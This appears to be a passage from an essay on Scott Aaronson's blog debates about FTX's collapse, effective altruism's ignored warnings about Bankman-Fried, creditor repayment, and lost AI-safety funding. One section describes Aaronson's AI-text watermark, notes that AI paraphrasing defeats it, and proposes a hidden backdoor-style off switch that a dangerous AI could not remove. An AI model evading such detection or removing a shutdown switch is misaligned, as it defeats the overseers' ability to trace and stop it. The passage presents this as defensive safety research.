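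His spending is stronger evidence. Treat quoted *The Verge*'s trial report that FTX spent more than $1 billion on celebrity endorsements and that Bankman-Fried moved ten times as much into one of his private companies as he spent on philanthropy. Aaronson replied that the philanthropic arm was giving away hundreds of millions and would soon have given billions. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* puts the Future Fund's grants to the movement's causes at more than $160 million, about 1% of the $15 billion Bankman-Fried was thought to be worth that autumn.

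A low figure doesn't settle the matter, because someone who earns to give may invest first to donate more later. But in comment 27 on Aaronson's first post, Ted pointed out that Bankman-Fried apparently never said when "later" would come, so the same reasoning could have justified waiting for the rest of his life.

Days after the bankruptcy, Vox published Bankman-Fried's interview with Kelsey Piper. He called ethics a "dumb game" and, according to a reader in comment 194, said that he told people the right things so that they would like him. He later tweeted that he had not expected Piper to publish the exchange. If that is true, he may have been franker than usual, though SR, who reported the tweet, warned that it could be another lie. A strict utilitarian could despise conventional morality and still want to save lives, so the interview is not the confession of false altruism that some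 readers took it to be. But it makes his statements about his own motives nearly worthless as evidence, so Aaronson's case depends mostly on the early donations.

Aaronson's confidence in Bankman-Fried's original good intentions changed a good deal. In comment 73, before the interview, he found "not the slightest reason to doubt" them. After it, a reader called MK asked him to choose between an honest altruist corrupted by money and fame and a cynic who used the movement as cover from the beginning. MK put the probability of the honest altruist at 5%, while Aaronson put it at 70% and doubted that evidence could really separate the two. A year later, after reading Lewis, he wrote that "none of it was an act".

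He also believed this because people had often told him that his own ideals were a sham, and he felt he should give Bankman-Fried the benefit of the doubt he wanted for himself. Seth Finkelstein objected in comment 83 on Aaronson's second post that the benefit of the doubt should shrink as the incentive to lie grows, and that a man with billions at stake is in a very different position from a blogger. Finkelstein is right about how to weigh a man's words, but the Jane Street donations are better evidence than Bankman-Fried's words, because they cost him money before he was famous.

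Karger's story of gradual corruption fits both the early donations and the later lies, and is probably the best account, but it doesn't clear effective altruism of blame. Marc Briand wrote in comment 26 that the trouble with planning to get rich and then do good is that few people know how they will behave under great pressure or temptation. Aaronson pointed to Bill Gates, whose giving has saved millions of lives. Briand replied that he gave rich donors full credit and distrusted only the plan. Another reader, Aspect, said that the plan assumes a person's character will stay the same as they get rich. Aaronson said that how to keep one's idealism was an "extremely interesting" question, and that he had no direct experience of it. If wealth corrupts sincere people, a movement that advises them to seek it needs some way to notice when they have been corrupted.

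### What the movement's leaders had been told

Later reporting showed that the leaders had been in a position to notice. Days after the collapse, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that in 2018 the Centre's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and taken no action. In March 2023, TIME published a much fuller account, based on documents and interviews with seven people.

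Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre. In April 2018 she and three other executives confronted him. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and resisting better accounting, and said that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

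According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One leader wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, an engineer who had left Alameda, recalled that MacAskill treated the matter as one person's word against another's. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019, for reasons the Centre has not explained to TIME. Yet in 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter and asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!"

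None of the people who gave warnings reported a specific crime, and those who left Alameda in 2018 could not have known about customers' deposits at FTX, because FTX did not yet exist. TIME also found that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at the Centre. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by another employee who quit in 2018, is less damning. Its author thought Bankman-Fried was a bad manager, but was free to tell job candidates not to join and received a fair payment for shares that no contract had promised. The author did agree that Alameda kept bad accounts and that this made bad accounts at FTX easier to predict.

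This evidence answers the question Aaronson put to util farmer. Binance could only watch FTX from outside, but the movement's leaders had heard from people who had worked with its founder. They could have stopped vouching for him without foreseeing a theft. Semafor mentions the counterargument that MacAskill and the Centre lacked the expertise to weigh the warning signs, and that investigating was a job for journalists and regulators. That is a poor excuse for disregarding colleagues who said that he lied, though it would be a good one for missing a flaw in FTX's software. MacAskill said after the collapse that the movement had emphasised honesty and integrity for years, which gave him more reason to take those reports seriously.

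MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because of an independent investigation that began in December 2022. The complaint in TIME's article was that the leaders had discounted warnings about Bankman-Fried's character and then taken his money, though nobody in the article accused them of a crime.

The Centre had already had trouble with another crypto donor, Ben Delo, whom American prosecutors charged over weak controls against money laundering at his exchange. Semafor reports that the Centre then promised to check all its donors and hired a firm to research those who gave more than $20,000 a year. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* recommends running such checks by default, because leaders who wait until they are almost certain about a warning sign will usually act too late. Routine checks would also have spared MacAskill from choosing between a friend's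 word and that of his former colleagues.

### The lessons Aaronson accepted and rejected

Near the end of the second discussion, in comment 91, Aaronson listed the lessons he would draw:

- Tell the truth, even when a lie seems to have better expected results, because lying turns you into a liar.
- Try to foresee and reduce risks instead of naively maximizing expected utility.
- If you are a utilitarian, understand the reasons for the Kelly criterion.
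- If you run a financial institution, keep proper accounts, keep customers' money separate and put qualified people in charge.

He also rejected lessons that others had proposed: that people should not try to be utilitarians or save the world, that making money in finance to give it away is evil, that nobody should take risks others might call hubristic, that self-described effective altruists are almost certainly con artists, that there should be no billionaires, and that cryptocurrency is nothing but a scam. He said only that this case could not establish these claims, not that all of them were false.

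J.D. pointed out that the advice about lying comes from virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person an action makes you. It is good advice for a utilitarian too, because a habitual liar soon loses the trust that most good plans depend on. Finkelstein accepted that a single case proves little, but called earning to give a road "littered with skulls" and thought its supporters were strangely incurious about how it can fail.

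Danylo Yakymenko asked what Aaronson would do when the next crypto billionaire came along promising to save the world. Aaronson replied that people who receive a grant have no duty to study the donor's balance sheet, but that he would tell anyone thinking of working for such a company, or investing in it, to ask how it would avoid FTX's failures. This standard is reasonable for a researcher with a small grant, but too lenient for leaders who introduce a donor to others and vouch for his character. Aaronson had asked his readers whether he had missed any major lessons, and he had missed one that *TIME* had made plain eight months earlier. When half of a company's staff leave and say that its founder lies, people should find out whether that is true before they recommend him to anyone.

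## Whether the fortune could have survived, and what AI safety lost

In his second post, Aaronson argued that an honest FTX could have lasted, mainly because of its finances. The exchange earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year in trading fees, he pointed out, apart from any investments. He also believed that John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, had recovered more than 90% of the missing customer money. FTX and Alameda had scattered the money across thousands of investments, nobody had kept a full list, and in the week of the run they could not find enough of it in time. Aaronson concluded that the money "was still there", and that better accounting might have prevented the collapse.

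### Whether an honest FTX would have been as large

Sebastian Zimmer, who knew people involved with FTX, questioned the fees in comment 1. Alameda was a market maker on FTX, always ready to buy and sell. A market maker might buy a coin at $99, sell it at $101 and keep the difference. If its prices are too generous, other traders profit at its expense. Zimmer said that Alameda made markets at a loss, and that its losses were what attracted customers. With sensible limits on Alameda's credit, FTX would not have lost customers' deposits but would have been much less successful. In comment 86, anon85 described a harsher theory, which the finance columnist Matt Levine had discussed. Alameda may have lost customers' deposits to other customers, whose winnings then attracted more deposits, as in a Ponzi scheme.

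Aaronson admitted in comment 3 that Zimmer's account, if true, would undermine his argument. He asked whether the small investors drawn by Super Bowl ads had cared about Alameda's role. They didn't need to, because customers can enjoy good prices without knowing who offers them. The ads also reached mainly Americans, who could not use FTX's main exchange. Aaronson's better question was how Alameda could have lost so much if most of the money later turned up. Tu, the former trader, had given another reason for doubt in the first thread. When customers' losses grew too large, FTX closed their positions by selling them to firms such as Alameda at prices that strongly favoured the buyers. Tu thought only a reckless firm could lose money on that business. Alameda may have gained there and lost elsewhere, but neither Zimmer nor anon85 gave figures.

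In comments 89 and 96, clayton argued that excessive betting could explain both Bankman-Fried's fortune and his ruin, even if Alameda traded at a profit. Suppose ten people started crypto firms in 2019 and all bet far too much. Nine would go broke without anyone noticing, and the tenth would become famous. If Bankman-Fried had bet carefully, his firm would have done about as well as others, and few people would have heard of him.

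Aaronson called this disagreement a crux in comment 92 and hoped to work out "which version of reality to believe" before he closed the thread. He never announced an answer, but in comment 121 he again wrote that FTX could have continued alongside Coinbase and Binance if Bankman-Fried had been less reckless.

Coinbase survived the crypto crash of 2022, so an honest exchange could last. It is less likely that one would have made Bankman-Fried one of the world's largest donors. FTX made a profit of $388 million in 2021, a boom year, according to accounts that CNBC obtained in 2022. Bankman-Fried owned about half the company, so his share was about $190 million. Most of his $15 billion was in shares and tokens, whose prices depended on confidence in FTX.

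### Repayment and solvency

Ilya M. pointed out in comment 34 that Aaronson had misread the 90% figure. Ray's team had proposed to give customers 90% of whatever it recovered. If it had recovered only half of what FTX owed them, they would have received 45 cents on the dollar. Mitchell Porter calculated from the same news article that the team had recovered $6.9 billion of an $8.7 billion shortfall, or about 80%, whereas many people had expected a total loss. In comment 87, anon85 said that customers' claims against FTX were selling for less than 55 cents on the dollar, and recommended buying them to anyone who believed the 90% figure.

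Claims against FTX turned out to be an excellent investment. In October 2024 a bankruptcy judge in Delaware approved a plan to pay out between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion. The 98% or so of creditors with claims of up to $50,000 would get around 119% of what FTX owed them, including interest. Anyone who had bought such a claim for 55 cents on the dollar would more than double their money.

The plan valued claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy and one bitcoin cost about $17,000. By the time the judge approved the plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. A customer who had kept one bitcoin on FTX would receive about $20,000, enough to buy a third of a bitcoin. The rise in prices also made the repayment possible, because FTX had left behind a large holding of Solana, a cryptocurrency whose price rose more than tenfold between the bankruptcy and the spring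 of 2024.

This recovery does not show that FTX was solvent in November 2022, with assets worth at least as much as its debts. Bankman-Fried's own figures gave a surplus of only $1 billion. A reader of Aaronson's first post quoted a tweet from that month in which Bankman-Fried listed a shortfall of $8 billion in assets he could sell at once, against $5.5 billion in assets that would take longer to sell and $3.5 billion in assets that were hard to sell. The surplus would disappear if the $9 billion in slower assets sold for 12% less than he hoped. Tu also noted that Bankman-Fried had valued the FTT token at about five times what anyone else would have paid.

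Ivo objected in comment 26 that better accounting would not have stopped the collapse, because FTX could not have sold its investments quickly enough. The objection is strong, because even a perfect list of assets would have shown shares in private companies, which take months to sell, while customers wanted their money that week. Good accounts might have helped a year earlier by revealing the shortfall while there was still time to cover it. But FTX had promised to keep its customers' coins, not just to own enough other assets to cover them. Ray told Judge Kaplan that when he took over, the exchange held 105 bitcoins, although its customers were entitled to nearly 100,000.

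Ray gave that figure in a March 2024 letter, after Bankman-Fried's lawyers had argued that his victims would lose nothing. Ray called this claim "categorically, callously, and demonstrably false". At the sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence because he can pay it back. In a document he published in October 2025, Bankman-Fried still argued that FTX had always been solvent and had merely run short of cash.

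A reader signing as Anon made the fullest case for him in comment 130 on Aaronson's second post. Anon wrote that Alameda was still worth at least $8 billion after the June 2022 crash, and that FTX might have survived if the head of Binance had not set off a run. That is possible, since prices recovered strongly over the next two years. But an FTX that survived this way would have been a fraud that happened to pay off, whereas Aaronson was imagining a business that had never used customers' deposits.

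### The Anthropic stake

The best evidence that the fortune could have done enormous good is its investment in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Bankman-Fried's companies paid $500 million for shares in 2022. Ray's team sold them in 2024, when they made up about 8% of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion. Zimmer had already said in 2023 that FTX's creditors "got pretty lucky" with Anthropic.

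They would have been far luckier if they could have waited. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares closed their first day up 17%, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. An 8% stake would be worth $140 billion at that price. This overstates the loss, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, diluting earlier investors' stakes. But even a 1% stake would be worth $17.5 billion, more than the FTX estate planned to pay all its creditors.

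Ray's team made no obvious mistake by selling. Its job was to repay people who had already waited more than a year, and keeping the stake would have meant risking their money on one young company. The stake also doesn't prove Aaronson right about an honest FTX, because it cost $500 million, more than the exchange's whole profit for 2021. An honest Bankman-Fried could have bought a smaller stake or raised the money from investors who knew the risks. Either way, he might have become one of the largest donors in history, mostly because of one lucky purchase.

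### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety mainly through the FTX Future Fund. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, the fund started in February 2022 and planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year. In its June update, it said it wanted to learn how to spend money on a large scale. One of its experiments was regranting, in which outside experts received budgets and chose the recipients. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports that by 1 September the staff had committed more than $160 million and the regrantors more than $50 million. The total is close to Bankman-Fried's share of FTX's profit for 2021, so an honest FTX might have sustained the fund at roughly this level, though not at $1 billion a year.

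Its AI grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant. FTX also gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which does research and warns the public about the dangers of AI. In September 2022 the fund announced the AI Worldview Prize, which Aaronson had thought of entering. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that changed the staff's minds about AI. The staff thought, for example, that if people built AI as capable as humans, there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. The largest prizes were for essays that moved such estimates far in either direction.

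The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Their letter, quoted by The Block, said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded their grants. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes them as "devastated" that the fund would probably never pay the grants it had promised. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to the recipients and offered to answer their questions in a personal capacity.

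Recipients who had already been paid also had reason to worry. When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate can demand the return of money it paid out shortly before it failed. These demands, called clawbacks, are meant to stop a few recipients from doing well at everyone else's expense. Effective Ventures, the charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Ray's team also investigated the payments to the Center for AI Safety. Clawbacks are fair to FTX's customers but hard on a small charity that has already spent its grant on salaries.

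In comment 87 on his first post, Aaronson told any rich readers that they had "a once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the Savior of Effective Altruism". No single donor took Bankman-Fried's place. Open Philanthropy, already the largest funder of AI safety, invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it reconsidered its standards. Bergal (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, a summary of grants by the smaller Long-Term Future Fund, that her fund had also become more selective at the end of 2022 because the field as a whole had less money.

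### The Texas lecture

Aaronson gave away the ideas he might have entered for the prize when the effective altruism club at the University of Texas invited him to speak. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2022), who often lectures on AI risk, dates the talk to 14 November 2022, three days after the bankruptcy filing, and wrote that his own lectures had never come close to its quality. Aaronson published an edited transcript two weeks later as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He told the students that the collapse was a calamity for their movement and that he felt terrible for the projects that had lost their funding and for FTX's customers.

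Most of the lecture was about AI. Since about 2006, Aaronson had known about people who worried that AI could destroy humanity, but he had kept his distance. He thought a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics to show researchers when they are wrong, and AI safety had neither. Without them, he feared, people would work on whatever the field's leaders considered important. He changed his mind because of systems such as GPT-3, a text generator, and DALL-E, an image generator. They were too weak to threaten anyone, but researchers could use them to test safety measures.

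Aaronson then described eight approaches, including building off switches, examining the inside of an AI's neural network and having AIs debate each other so that humans can judge which is right. His own main project was a way to identify text written by AI. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick with one that looks random but depends on a secret key. The picks slightly favour certain sequences of tokens, and anyone with the key can check whether a text contains unusually many of them. A few hundred tokens were usually enough to tell. Changing a few words does not remove the signal, but having another AI paraphrase the text does.

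He also proposed a hidden off switch for dangerous AIs. Cryptographers had shown how to train a simple neural network to respond to a secret input that nobody can find by inspecting the network. Aaronson suggested using such an input to shut down a dangerous AI, which would be unable to find and remove the switch. He admitted that nobody had tested the idea. He didn't need the Future Fund for any of this work, because OpenAI employed him and had the models he wanted to study.

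### Whether AI safety lacked money or people

Aaronson's career fits Vanessa Kosoy's argument, in comment 112 on his first post, that a scandal could hurt AI safety more than extra money could help it. She thought the field already had nearly all the money it could use but was short of talented people. A bad reputation would drive talented people away and make powerful people take the field less seriously.

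The Long-Term Future Fund's figures count against Kosoy's view that the field had enough money. Bergal reports that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Some of the 2023 applicants had probably lost FTX funding, and many applications may have been weak. But applications had already nearly doubled in 2022, even though the Future Fund was giving generously for most of that year. Funding also affects the supply of talent more than Kosoy suggested, since people are more likely to enter a field when they expect to be paid.

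Her fear for the field's reputation was reasonable, but the field soon gained prominent support. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and made AI a subject of everyday conversation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many leading researchers. That year the British government set aside £100 million for a team that became its AI Safety Institute. The scandal badly hurt effective altruism's reputation and may have deterred some people from joining AI safety, but it clearly did not stop powerful people from listening to concerns about AI risk.

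Funding has recovered too, though slowly. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety, about a fifth of what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes by September 2022. Much larger sums may follow. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to medical research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. After Anthropic's flotation, even a small part of that would exceed everything the Future Fund gave. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so they are far easier to value and sell than Bankman-Fried's holdings were. But charities that plan around these pledges are again relying on the fortunes of a few companies,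 and the Future Fund's grantees saw promised money disappear quickly.
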